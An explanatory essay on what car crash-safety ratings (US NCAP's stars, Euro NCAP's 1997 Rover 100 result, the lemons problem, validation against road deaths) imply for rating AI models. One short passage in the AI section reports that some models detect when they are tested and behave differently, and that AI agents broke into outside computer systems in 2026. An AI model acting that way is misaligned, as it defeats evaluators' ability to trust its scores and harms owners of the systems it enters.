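# What car safety ratings imply for AI safety ratings

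## What a safety rating does and the four conditions behind it

A safety rating is a published grade that compares products on safety. A product does not need a good rating to be sold. The best-known examples are for cars. Testers run a new model into a barrier, measure the forces on the dummies inside, and publish a score that buyers can look up. The United States began in 1979 with its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). Europe, Japan, Australia and others set up their own programmes from the 1990s, and carmakers now advertise their crash-test stars.

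For two decades before that, American carmakers had held that safety does not sell, and the ratings are usually credited with proving them wrong. Several organisations now publish similar grades for AI models or the companies that build them. It is unclear whether those grades can do for AI what the star ratings did for cars. The success of the car ratings is usually attributed to four conditions: a standard test, independent testers, a simple scale and visible harm. All four address the same problem, that buyers cannot see how safe a product is.

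### Why hidden safety earns nothing

A customer can judge a car's paint and legroom in the showroom and its acceleration on a test drive, but not how its frame will fold in a crash. The customer has only a brochure to go on, without the maker's drawings and test results.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car), showed that if buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, both sell at the same price, which depends on the average quality buyers expect. For example, if makers charge whatever buyers think a car is worth, two cars that look alike and differ only in the frame will sell for the same amount.

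| | Plain car | Safer car |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $20,000 | $20,600 |
| Worth to a buyer who knows which it is | $21,000 | $22,000 |
| Maker's profit if buyers can tell | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Maker's profit if they cannot, with equal numbers on sale at $21,500 | $1,500 | $900 |

The better frame pays for itself when buyers can tell the cars apart. If they can't, the maker that spent the extra $600 earns less than its rival and would do better to build the plain car too. Once both makers do that, the price drops to $21,000 and neither builds the better frame, even though buyers would gladly have paid for it.

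The problem gets worse with more competitors. If there are ten makers of equal size and one adds the frame, the average value of the cars on sale rises by $100. That maker spends $600 and gets back $100, while each of the other nine gets $100 without spending anything. Akerlof's general point is that the returns to good quality go mostly to the whole group of sellers.

Akerlof's own example was a used-car market in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price p, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that at ¾p, which is less than the price. No cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. New cars still sell because buyers can see many other features worth paying for, but a feature they can't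 see tends to disappear.

Seat belts in the mid-1950s were close to a pure case of a product whose safety buyers could not judge by looking. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, describes a rush of new suppliers with no agreed standard. In 1956 Consumers Union, a non-profit product tester, bought 39 brands, priced from about $5 to $16, and tested them in a laboratory. Twenty-six failed, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards.

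Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as ways markets cope when buyers can't judge quality. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics, explain why these often fall short: an owner may be unable to trace a failure to a defect, people buy some goods too rarely to learn from experience, and warranties tend to cover only outright breakdown. All three problems apply to crash protection. Few drivers have a crash that would show how well their car protects them, and those who do can't find out how another car would have performed in the same crash.

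In theory, the makers of safe cars should publish their own results, by an argument economists call unravelling. The best maker publishes because buyers would otherwise judge it by the average of all makers. That lowers the average among those who stay silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst maker stays silent. The argument holds only if outsiders can verify the claims and publishing costs nothing. In practice, unravelling often stalls, as *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out, because sellers pick flattering figures, delay or bury the others, or add so much complexity that comparison becomes hard. An AI developer can easily do this by advertising the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) on which its model does well and under-reporting the model's risks.

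### Ratings and minimum standards

A minimum standard is a legal requirement that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. American cars are subject to both a standard and a rating, which once used almost the same frontal crash test. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars reach the minimum performance the federal standards require in certain crash tests, and the government checks only a limited number. The rating program, NCAP, had no pass mark and ran the frontal test at 35 miles per hour instead of 30 so that differences between cars would show up more clearly.

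A legal minimum gives a carmaker little reason to exceed it. Joan Claybrook ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, when it launched NCAP. In a speech forty years later, published by the Australian road safety body NRSPP, she recalled a 1978 conversation with Pete Estes, the president of General Motors (GM). Estes admitted that GM tested its cars for the 30 mph standard at only 31 mph. Claybrook had presumed that every maker left a margin of 4 or 5 mph to allow for variation on the production line. NHTSA could publish results at 35 mph without a new rule, but raising the standard itself was politically impossible because the government had only just issued its air bag rule, with a 30 mph test, after ten years of controversy.

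Dranove and Jin note that a minimum standard does not distinguish among the products that meet it. A rating does, but a car with the lowest rating can still be sold legally. Ratings and standards can also influence each other. Dranove and Jin credit the mandatory disclosure of rollover risk, which Congress ordered in 2000, with fostering minimum rollover standards in 2005. GAO also found that NHTSA was raising the test speed in its frontal crash standard to match the NCAP test, which would make the speed used for ratings a minimum requirement.

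### "Safety doesn't sell"

The slogan goes back to Ford's 1956 models. Ford gave them stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, and offered seat belts and padding as options. It set aside a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Chevrolet, with new styling and more horsepower, pulled ahead over the winter. By March Ford was running advertisements without the safety theme, and the industry concluded that safety had hurt sales.

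Ronan's figures do not support that. Ford's factory sales of cars fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Buyers ordered the padding on 45 percent of Fords, compared with 4 percent for power steering in its first year. Between 11 and 14 percent ordered belts, depending on which Ford figure one uses, and buckle suppliers that had been getting orders for 50 a month suddenly faced demand for 1,000 a day.

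Ronan's conclusion that safety did sell goes a little far. Much of the evidence comes from Ford itself, and buyers who added a $16 pad to a Ford they were already buying did not choose Ford for its safety. Only 14 percent of that year's Ford buyers called safety their most important motive. Still, there is no evidence in the figures that the campaign drove customers away.

In 1980, car executives still believed that safety didn't influence buyers, though the evidence no longer supported this. *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* (Gordon, 2021) reports that a Ford vice president told Jack Gillis, a 30-year-old NHTSA employee, that summer that Ford had studied the matter at length and found that people say they care about safety when asked, but don't consider it in the showroom. Executives at the other car companies had told Gillis the same thing.

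Gillis ran his own focus groups and found the executive half right. People cared about safety but didn't consider it when choosing a car, because they assumed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe. Both assumptions were wrong. Federal standards covered little, and cars that met them could perform very differently in a faster crash.

Akerlof's buyers know that lemons exist and mark every car down for the risk. The people in the focus groups did not even suspect that some cars were safer than others, so they had no reason to look for information about it. In both cases, a safer car earns no premium. Gillis later argued in Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) that makers had no incentive to improve crash performance because nobody could choose a car by it. He calls the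 remedy "regulation by information".

The focus group story deserves some caution, because it was published four decades later and Gillis has spent most of his career publishing crash ratings. But Claybrook's recollection is consistent with it. She told Gordon that about 200,000 people a year wrote to NHTSA in those years asking for safety information about cars.

### What each condition supplies

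A standard test makes results comparable. Every car hits the same barrier at the same speed, so a difference in the result comes from the car. In 1956, Ford's dealers had brochures with photographs of crashed Fords and Chevrolets, but customers had no good way of knowing whether the crashes were alike. The usual account tends to skip an assumption behind this condition, which is that the test has predictive validity, meaning that a better score predicts less harm in actual use. M. Granger Morgan, who chaired a National Research Council committee on car safety information, wrote in *Using Safety Labels to Make Cars Safer* (2001) that the aim is cars that protect people on real roads, and warned that a car can do well in a few specified tests without doing that.

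Buyers have more reason to believe a rating from an independent tester, because they know that a maker grading its own cars can choose which results to release. GAO describes how NHTSA bought its crash-test cars from ordinary dealers so that manufacturers could not send specially prepared ones. But being a separate organisation is not enough to make a tester credible. Dranove and Jin mention the bond rating agencies, which were separate from the firms they graded but still drew much of the blame for the 2008 financial crisis, for giving favourable ratings while seeming to ignore the risks.

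Safety ratings use a simple scale because people have to be able to use them. NHTSA at first published numerical injury scores for the head, chest and upper leg. It switched to stars after congressional committees, in their requests for the 1992 budget year, asked for a better way to inform buyers. A simple scale leaves out detail, and many of the safety experts on Morgan's committee thought it impossible to reduce the data to one measure. The committee then asked them to imagine that a son or daughter had moved to a planet with unfamiliar car companies and wanted advice on what to buy. The experts agreed that they would look at the crash data, add their own experience and name the cars they thought safest, which meant that a summary grade was possible, though imperfect.

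An experiment with AI systems gives some support for keeping ratings simple. Erlei and colleagues had people work through three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and let them delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Each system's quality was scored on two measures, its accuracy and the data behind it. People who saw only the accuracy score avoided bad systems at high rates, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems, though it shrank when most of the systems were bad. People who saw both scores also avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost around a fifth of what full delegation would have earned them. We can draw only limited conclusions about safety from the study because it measured accuracy and each participant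 bore the consequences of their own poor choices.

Visible harm supplies the motive for disclosure. Dranove and Jin don't include it among disclosure's defining features, but it recurs throughout their history of the subject. The US food and drug law of 1906 followed *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's exposé of the meat-packing industry, and the drug amendments of 1962 followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. They cite a political science explanation that the benefits of disclosure are spread thinly over millions of consumers while the costs fall on a few sellers, so it takes a scandal to overcome the sellers' opposition. For cars, people who thought all models were equally safe also had to be shown the harm, and Claybrook's agency released photographs of wrecked cars and mangled dummies along with the test results. Researchers can also compare deaths and injuries on the road with the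 test scores to see whether the test was any good.

### Frontier models, their buyers and the harms people fear

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text and code, answer questions, work with images and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

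Not everyone who uses an AI model pays for it. Some people subscribe, and others use a free version. Employers and public bodies buy access for their staff. Software firms pay according to how much text a model processes and build the model into their own products, whose users may not know which model they are using. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can run or alter them.

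Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, and attackers use it in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Malfunctions include ordinary errors, such as faulty code or bad advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Some of these harms are well documented, while others are uncertain but would be severe.

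Safety is at least as hard to see in an AI model as in a car. Users see how a model answers their own questions, but they can't tell from that how it would answer a would-be poisoner. A good rating could inform them, but it may not change what they buy. In the two-car example, the better frame was worth $1,000 to the buyer because it protected the buyer. Safeguards against misuse mostly protect strangers, so a customer comparing subscriptions may place no value on them, or a negative value if they block a legitimate request. (A company worried about lawsuits or its reputation might pay something.) A rating also leaves the worst product on sale, which is tolerable for a flimsy car but much harder to accept for a model that could help someone kill thousands.

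Four car cases and five AI cases test the conditions. The American five-star rating shows what a standard test and a simple scale can do, and what happens to them when nearly every car scores well. Euro NCAP, which began in 1997 and published a damning result for the Rover 100, illustrates the role of independent testers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, later added a crash test in which only a corner of the car's front hits the barrier. That test lets us check predictive validity and whether ratings changed sales and designs. Pedestrian scores and vehicle weight raise a condition missing from the usual four, that the buyer and the person at risk should be the same.

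AILuminate and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index score how models handle harmful requests, and they are the closest thing AI has to a standard test with a simple scale. The AI Safety Index also uses a simple scale, but it grades companies instead of products. Outside evaluators of frontier models depend on developers for access, which calls their independence into question. Some models can detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, so their scores may not predict how they behave in use. The cases of children's chatbots and the AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 bear on whether the harm is visible and whether the people hurt were the ones who chose the product.

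## The US five-star rating: how a crash became a score

The first American rating tests took place in 1978, on cars of the 1979 model year. A cable tows the car along a track at 35 mph until its whole front end hits a rigid wall. Two dummies built like average-sized men sit belted in the front seats, and instruments inside them record the acceleration of the head and chest and the force along each thigh. As GAO explains, the crash is equivalent to hitting an identical car head-on, with both moving at 35 mph, so frontal ratings only allow comparisons between cars of similar weight.

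A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the extra 5 mph over the legal test gives the structure and the belts 36 percent more energy to absorb. In most of the first 13 cars, the passenger compartment buckled badly, and the steering wheel often came back into the driver dummy's head. More than half of the dummy readings exceeded the federal standard's limits. The driver and the passenger in the same car could also fare very differently.

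Running a standard test takes money and time. In 2004 NHTSA spent $7.7 million on 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests. About 85 percent of the new vehicles sold had a crash rating, because a result carries over until the maker redesigns the model. But Americans had already bought 46 percent of that year's new vehicles by the time the agency published its last 2004 results. NHTSA added a side crash test for 1997 models and a rollover rating for 2001 models. The frontal test is the oldest of the three, and researchers have checked it most closely against real crashes.

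### From dummy readings to stars

NHTSA chose stars after testing several formats with focus groups in 1993. The stars first appeared on 1994 models (Hackney and Kahane, 1995, *The New Car Assessment Program*). To award them, the agency had to convert the forces measured on a crash-test dummy into a person's risk of injury.

The star rating started from two readings, one for the chest and one for the head. The chest reading is a deceleration in g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. The head reading is the head injury criterion, or HIC, which depends on how hard the head decelerates and for how long. To calculate it, engineers take a short interval of the crash, raise the head's average acceleration (in g) to the power 2.5, and multiply by the length of the interval in seconds. HIC is the largest result for any interval, usually of up to 36 thousandths of a second. A steady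 60 g for that long gives a HIC of about 1,000, which was the legal limit. Doubling the duration doubles the result, while doubling the acceleration multiplies it by more than five.

A dummy can't bleed or break a rib, so these numbers mean nothing until someone links them to human injuries. Researchers had applied measured forces to biological specimens and graded the damage on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). Fitting curves to such data gave the chance of an injury of level 4 or worse, which the scale calls severe. For the 1994 stars, the curves were:

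P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

Both curves are S-shaped. A HIC of 1,000 means an 18 percent chance of a severe head injury, and the chance reaches 50 percent at about 1,430. A chest acceleration of 60 g, the legal limit, means a 20 percent chance of a severe chest injury, and 80 g means a 50 percent chance.

NHTSA then combined the two risks, on the grounds that people with several injuries are more likely to die:

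P = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

Adding the two risks would count people with both injuries twice, so the formula subtracts the product of the risks. As a simplification, it treats the two injuries as independent in a given crash. A frail person is more likely than a sturdy one to suffer both, and to the extent that this happens, the formula makes the combined risk a little too high.

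A combined risk of 10 percent or less earned five stars. The limit was 20 percent for four stars, 35 percent for three and 45 percent for two. Anything above 45 percent got one star. The 1994 Chevrolet Caprice, a large sedan, shows how this worked.

| 1994 Chevrolet Caprice | Driver | Front passenger |
|---|---|---|
| HIC | 712 | 1,058 |
| Chest deceleration | 52 g | 63 g |
| Chance of severe head injury | 7.4% | 21.3% |
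| Chance of severe chest injury | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Combined chance | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Stars | 4 | 2 |

The passenger's readings were above both legal limits, but the Caprice was legal because the law applied those limits at 30 mph. A car with readings exactly at both limits in the faster crash would have had a combined risk of 34 percent and earned three stars.

The passenger in this car faced about twice the driver's risk. NHTSA published a separate rating for each seat, and its officials argued against a single grade because a good result in one place could hide a bad one elsewhere. The programmes in Europe and Australia did combine their results, because they believed too much detail confused buyers.

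Star ratings lose information even for a single seat. A driver risk of 11 percent earned the same four stars as the Caprice's 19 percent, while 21 percent would have earned three. Chance can easily produce a two-point difference. In the early 1980s NHTSA crashed 14 Chevrolet Citations that had come off the assembly line one after another. The standard deviation was 26 percent of the average for the driver's head readings and 10 percent for the chest readings. If the Caprice driver's head and chest readings had been worse by those percentages, the combined risk would have been 28 percent, which is three stars. A result that bad would be unusual, but buyers couldn't tell which cars were close to a cutoff.

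Stars may also make a rating sound better than it is. According to GAO, a 1996 National Academy of Sciences study called stars inherently positive symbols. Officials of a consumer group made the same complaint, noting that most people would be content with a three-star hotel. In the 1994 crash rating, three stars meant that a person in the rated seat had between a one in five and a one in three chance of severe injury.

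### Checking the scores against deaths

A better score should mean fewer deaths on the road, but this is hard to confirm because death rates depend so much on how people drive. Cars popular with young men are in a lot of fatal crashes even when they are as sturdy as any other. Deaths per registered car were almost unrelated to the early test results. Among models from 1979 to 1981, those that met the head injury limit in the 35 mph test had 207 driver deaths a year per million cars, and those that failed had 217.

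Congress asked NHTSA for a proper check, and Kahane (1994), working for the agency, found a way to remove the effect of how people drive. He looked only at head-on collisions between two cars, so both drivers were in the same crash. A reckless driver may have caused the collision, but who was reckless hardly affects which driver dies. That depends mainly on the weights of the two cars, the age and sex of the drivers, and how well each car protects its driver.

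Kahane took his crashes from the national register of fatal accidents. He needed collisions in which both drivers had worn belts, at least one had died, and both cars matched, or nearly matched, a model that NHTSA had tested. He found 396, involving cars from the model years 1979 to 1991. He also worked out formulas for how many deaths to expect based only on the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex. The formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars as among the 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars who collide with them.

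Kahane could then check whether cars with poor test scores had more deaths than expected. In 125 of the collisions, one car had a driver's chest reading above 56 g in the test and the other had a reading of 56 g or less. In the cars with the higher readings, 80 drivers died, against an expected 68.2, while in the cars with the lower readings, 74 died, against an expected 77.6. Dividing the ratio of actual deaths (74/80) by the ratio of expected deaths (77.6/68.2) gives a risk 19 percent lower in the cars with the better score. Kahane repeated the comparison with other measures and cut-off points.

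| Basis for splitting the cars | Good score | Poor score | Collisions | Lower risk of death in the good car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (HIC) | under 1,000 | over 1,200 | 113 | 14% |
| Chest | 56 g or less | over 56 g | 125 | 19% |
| Thigh force | under 1,600 lb on each leg and 2,600 lb in total | over either limit | 132 | 20% |
| Weighted composite of all three | under 0.6 | over 0.6 | 117 | 26% |

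All of these differences are statistically significant. Kahane estimates that overall, the driver of the car with the good score had a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of dying than the driver of an equally heavy car with a poor score. The collisions happened at different speeds and angles, with drivers of every size. Few can have closely resembled the laboratory crash, so the test measured something about protection in frontal crashes generally.

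The composite is weaker evidence than the other results, because Kahane chose its weights to fit these same crashes. The best fit gave heavy weight to the chest and thigh readings and very little to the head, whereas the star formula that NHTSA introduced in the same period weighted the head and chest equally and left out the thighs. Kahane did not fully understand why thigh forces should predict deaths, since leg injuries seldom kill. He suggested that well-designed cars tend to score well on everything. In a smaller, stricter set of 310 collisions, the head and thigh readings predicted deaths about equally well, so there is no good reason to prefer one set of weights.

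Newer cars did better than older ones in the same kind of comparison. In 241 head-on collisions between a car from 1979–82 and one from 1983–91, drivers of the newer cars had a 22 percent lower risk of death after adjustment. From a larger sample of 1,189 crashes, Kahane calculated a risk index in which 100 is average. It fell from 119 for cars from 1979–82 to 95 for 1983–86 and 91 for 1987–91. Over the same three periods, the share of cars with a poor composite score fell from 49 percent to 14 percent and then 9 percent.

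As Kahane said, this does not establish that the ratings saved those lives. His statistical study can't determine how much of the improvement NCAP caused. Carmakers were also responding to regulations, lawsuits and each other. He also did not promise that a particular model with a good score would be safer than a particular model with a poor one.

In his figures, the poor scorers were mostly the oldest cars, and although he adjusted for weight, age and sex, he apparently did not adjust for model year. Some of the 20 to 25 percent may therefore reflect a general difference between cars of 1980 and cars of 1990. The study gives less direct evidence about which of this year's models is safer, which is what someone choosing between two new cars wants to know.

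It is still much better evidence than most ratings have. It was possible because the United States kept a register of every fatal crash, with the make and model of each car. Validating an AI safety rating this way would require a comparable record of who was harmed and which AI model was involved.

### When nearly every car earns four or five stars

As cars improved, the star ratings became less useful to buyers comparing them. Public Citizen's *Comments on Request for Comments; Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a consumer group's letter to NHTSA, reports that about 30 percent of 1979 models would have received four or five stars for the driver, and that 88 percent of 2003 models did. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) puts the figure for 2007 models at 98 percent.

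This is grade compression, the loss of information when nearly every product earns a top grade. Much of it came from real improvement, since average HIC in Kahane's cars had already fallen from 1,052 to 827 by the late 1980s. But buyers could no longer use the rating to tell cars apart, and a carmaker could not gain another star by cutting a model's risk from 9 percent to 4 percent.

Products can also get high grades because a test no longer measures the differences between them. The insurers' institute, IIHS, gave 27 vehicles its lowest grade in its side crash test, mostly because they had no side air bags. GAO found that 21 of those 27 had four or five stars from NHTSA for side crashes. IIHS used a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV, while NHTSA's was lower, about the height of a car's front. NHTSA also left head injuries out of its side star ratings, so a vehicle could earn four or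 five stars while doing little to protect occupants' heads.

NHTSA decided on an overhaul in July 2008. The wall and the speed stayed the same, but the dummies and the arithmetic changed. A small female dummy took over the front passenger seat after General Motors produced crash data showing that small women in that seat were at particular risk. The frontal rating now took in the neck and the thighs as well as the head and chest, and for the chest it used how far the ribs are pushed in instead of deceleration. It counted injuries from level 3 (serious) upwards, or level 2 for the thighs, because severe injuries are rarer. The formula for combining them is the old one extended to four parts of the body:

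P = 1 − (1 − P(head)) × (1 − P(neck)) × (1 − P(chest)) × (1 − P(thigh))

NHTSA also changed the star thresholds. It set the line between three and four stars at about 15 percent, the average injury risk for drivers in 2008 models.

| Stars | 1994 rules: chance of severe injury to head or chest | 2008 rules: chance of serious injury to head, neck, chest or thigh |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less | under 10% |
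| 4 | 11–20% | 10% to under 15% |
| 3 | 21–35% | 15% to under 20% |
| 2 | 36–45% | 20% to under 40% |
| 1 | 46% or more | 40% or more |

The Caprice driver's 19 percent earned four stars in 1994 but would have earned three under the new limits, even without counting the extra injuries.

NHTSA also dropped its resistance to a single grade. It introduced an overall score in which frontal crashes count for five twelfths, side crashes for four twelfths and rollovers for three twelfths, in proportion to the injuries each causes, and it kept the separate ratings for buyers who wanted them. But focus groups found stars and letter grades hard to understand for crash avoidance equipment, such as lane departure warnings. They preferred a plain list of the equipment each car had, so NHTSA used a list.

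The 2008 rules almost guaranteed that the problem would return, because they fixed the 15 percent baseline for later years. NHTSA did this so that buyers could compare new cars with older ones, but it meant that ratings would rise as cars improved. A baseline that moved with the average would have kept ratings spread out, but an unchanged model could then have lost a star. NHTSA kept the option of adjusting the baseline later, after asking for public comment. It had set the five-star threshold for frontal crashes so that only about the best 15 percent of 2008 models would meet it. Of the cars it tested for the 2020 model year, 73 percent earned five stars.

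The overhaul was due for 2010 models but took effect with 2011 models. In 2015 NHTSA proposed another overhaul, with half stars, a more lifelike dummy and an angled frontal crash, but never adopted it. NHTSA still describes its frontal test as a 35 mph crash into a fixed barrier, with the same limits of 10, 15, 20 and 40 percent that it chose in 2008. Its newest addition is a test of pedestrian protection. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from model year 2027, made by 10 carmakers, met the agency's criteria.

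Part of the delay comes from NHTSA's procedure for changing a rating. The agency first wants evidence of a significant safety need, car designs that can meet it, a likely benefit and an objective test. It then publishes a proposal, collects comments and does more research if necessary. Sometimes it repeats these steps with a second proposal before issuing a final decision, which leaves carmakers time to prepare. Its policy has also been to change the legal standard before the rating. IIHS can change a test by an internal decision, and Euro NCAP, which no single government controls, has revised its tests much faster than NHTSA.

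The slow procedure has some merit, because it gives carmakers a fair hearing and in 2008 it brought in the data that led regulators to put a small female dummy in the passenger seat. It suits a legal standard, where a mistake can force a car off the market. A mistaken rating does less damage, and ratings lose their value quickly once they are out of date, so they have more to gain from frequent revision.

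### One crash at one speed

Hackney and Kahane noted a long-standing concern that a front end designed to do well in the 35 mph test could be wrong for other speeds and other kinds of frontal crash. This is called designing to the test, or improving the measured result without improving actual safety as much.

Critics of the programme now argue that this has happened. They first point out that the tested crash is rare. A car that hits the wall at 35 mph bounces back slightly, so its speed changes by about 39 mph. In NHTSA's national sample of crashes from 1994 to 2015, only 0.33 percent of belted people in frontal crashes experienced a change of speed between 35 and 40 mph. Those crashes accounted for 8.6 percent of the group's severe injuries, while about half occurred at changes of speed below 26 mph.

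The critics also point out that the dummy readings have barely changed in decades. In small and midsize cars, the driver's head readings fell by 40 percent between about 1980 and 1990 and were 76 percent below their starting level by 2020, but the change since 2000 is not statistically significant. Chest deceleration fell by 18 percent in the first decade and was only 22 percent below its starting level in 2020. In the critics' view, carmakers redesigned their cars in response to the first tests and have since been adjusting belts and air bags to earn stars.

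That adjustment could even do harm. Belts and air bags have to be fairly stiff to stop an average-sized man from 35 mph in the space available. In a crash at 20 mph, belts and air bags that stiff may press harder than necessary on an older person's ribs. Some crash data fit this account. When a car's speed changed by 35 to 40 mph in a crash, the risk of severe injury fell from 14.1 percent in 1988 to 1991 to 7.3 percent in 1994 to 2015. The risk rose for changes of 20 to 30 mph. The critics calculate that the gains and losses almost cancel, leaving the overall risk at about 0.28 percent in both periods.

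That calculation is weaker than it looks, because about half of the losses in it come from an assumption. The critics had no figure from the earlier period for crashes below 20 mph, so they assumed that the risk in those crashes had risen by the same proportion as at 20 to 30 mph.

A second comparison, by model year, has a different weakness in that its estimates are too imprecise to show whether risk fell. Among belted drivers in frontal crashes, the risk of serious injury was 1.66 percent in cars built before 1990 and 1.39 percent in those from 2010 onwards, with standard errors of 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points. Because of those errors, the critics treat the difference as no meaningful change, but the comparison could not have detected an improvement of the size Kahane found, which would be about 0.4 points.

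A crash can be rare and still be worth testing. Public Citizen, arguing for a faster test, cited NHTSA figures showing that crashes with a change of speed of 40 mph or more involved 0.4 percent of front-seat occupants in frontal crashes but 30 percent of the deaths. A severe test makes sense if the aim is to prevent deaths, but the critics are right that one severe crash is a narrow basis for a grade if the aim is to prevent injuries of all kinds. NHTSA considered both a faster test and a slower one before its 2008 decision and adopted neither. It said it lacked the data to design a slower test.

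Kahane and the critics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the big gains came early. Kahane's index of risk dropped sharply after the 1982 models and only slightly after 1986. They also measured different outcomes, with Kahane looking at deaths and the critics at mostly survivable injuries.

Kahane's evidence cannot settle whether the stars on a new car mean much today. His newest cars date from 1991, and he compared cars with clearly bad scores to all those that did better. A car just inside his strictest limits for a good score, with a HIC of 900 and a chest reading of 56 g, has a combined risk of 27 percent, or three stars under the 1994 rules. His results are a good reason to have avoided the worst cars of the 1980s, but they do not show that a five-star car protects its driver better than a four-star one. Most buyers since the early 2000s have only had a choice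 between four and five stars.

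## Euro NCAP in 1997: independent testers and the Rover 100

The first European ratings separated cars more clearly. On 4 February 1997 Euro NCAP, a new partnership of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published crash results for seven small hatchbacks, rated out of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three, the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Renault Clio and Vauxhall Corsa earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one.

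In the frontal test, each car hit a crushable barrier at 40 mph, and the barrier covered only 40 percent of the car's front. According to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, the test was meant to imitate the deadliest kind of head-on crash of the time, in which two cars hit each other off-centre. An offset barrier is harder on the passenger compartment than the American wall because it puts the load on one side of the car instead of spreading it over the whole front. Testers also ran a side crash and fired dummy heads and legs at the front of each car to assess how badly it would injure pedestrians.

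The Rover's passenger compartment gave way. According to the test sheet from Euro NCAP (1997), the crash pushed the pillar in front of the driver's door back by 488 mm. The door split apart, the dashboard came partly loose and the steering wheel moved back 312 mm. The testers needed tools to open the driver's door afterwards. In the side crash, the car protected the driver's chest and abdomen poorly. But the testers wrote that a little improvement would have earned the Rover a second star, so it may have been closer to the two-star cars than the grades suggested.

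### Who ran and paid for the tests

*The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a history by people from Euro NCAP and its member bodies, traces the programme to the British Department of Transport and its Transport Research Laboratory. In its account, the Swedish National Road Administration, the international federation of motoring clubs (FIA) and International Testing, which represented consumer organisations, joined the Department in Euro NCAP in November 1996. A minister's answer in Hansard (1997), the record of the British parliament, also lists Britain's two big motoring clubs, the AA and the RAC, among the members, none of which was a carmaker.

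The Department bought two of each small car, at an average of £8,500. The Independent's *Nice car*, written the day after the release, put the cost of the testing programme at £1 million. Because the Department owned the cars and the partners published the results, Rover could not supply a specially prepared car or hold back a bad score. But the minister promised not to publish what makers had told the testers in confidence about their own crash tests.

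Carmakers had more influence over money and politics. They had fought to deny the programme European funding, The Independent reported, and Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for industry, had written to warn safety organisations that such tests could damage the "brand image" of European manufacturers. The first tests went ahead because a national government was already paying for them.

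Euro NCAP became an association under Belgian law in 1998, and a full-time secretariat in Brussels took over running it in 1999. By 2016 it had 12 members: six national governments, the regional government of Catalonia, the FIA, the German and Italian motoring clubs, a consumer federation and a British insurers' research centre.

The testers also used their own judgment, which is of little use unless they are independent. Dummies sit in a fixed position, so their knees always hit the same small patches of dashboard, and carmakers had generally kept those patches free of hazards. Euro NCAP's inspectors checked everything else a knee could reach and deducted points for hard objects. The Rover 600, a family car, protected the dummy's head well in the frontal test, but Euro NCAP (1997) also marked that result down because the steering wheel had moved far enough to endanger a shorter or taller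 driver.

### The industry's objections and the Volvo S40

"These tests have been designed on purpose so that cars fail them," said Roger King of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry association. He added that makers did not build cars to such standards, so the cars could not possibly meet them. Rover complained that the tests were too fast and more severe than the law required. Adrian Hobbs of the Transport Research Laboratory replied that the testers had to consider speeds at which people were likely to die. In a scathing newspaper column, *It was said that if front ends were safe in 40mph shunts*, Green (1997) reported a further argument from the industry association, that a front end strong enough for a 40 mph crash would crush the tail of the car ahead.

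King was partly right. The only full-scale crash test that European law then required was a full-width impact with a rigid block, intended only to limit how far the steering column moved. Manufacturers had designed their cars to meet that law, but some had gone well beyond it, and buyers couldn't tell which.

Leading manufacturers also claimed that no car could earn four stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017). Five months later, the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so. Euro NCAP (1997) found no major failings in its frontal crash test.

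| Frontal crash, 1997 | Rover 100 | Rover 600 | Volvo S40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar in front of driver's door pushed back | 488 mm | 215 mm | 48 mm |
| Steering wheel pushed back | 312 mm | 166 mm | 59 mm |
| Passenger compartment | unstable | unstable | stable |
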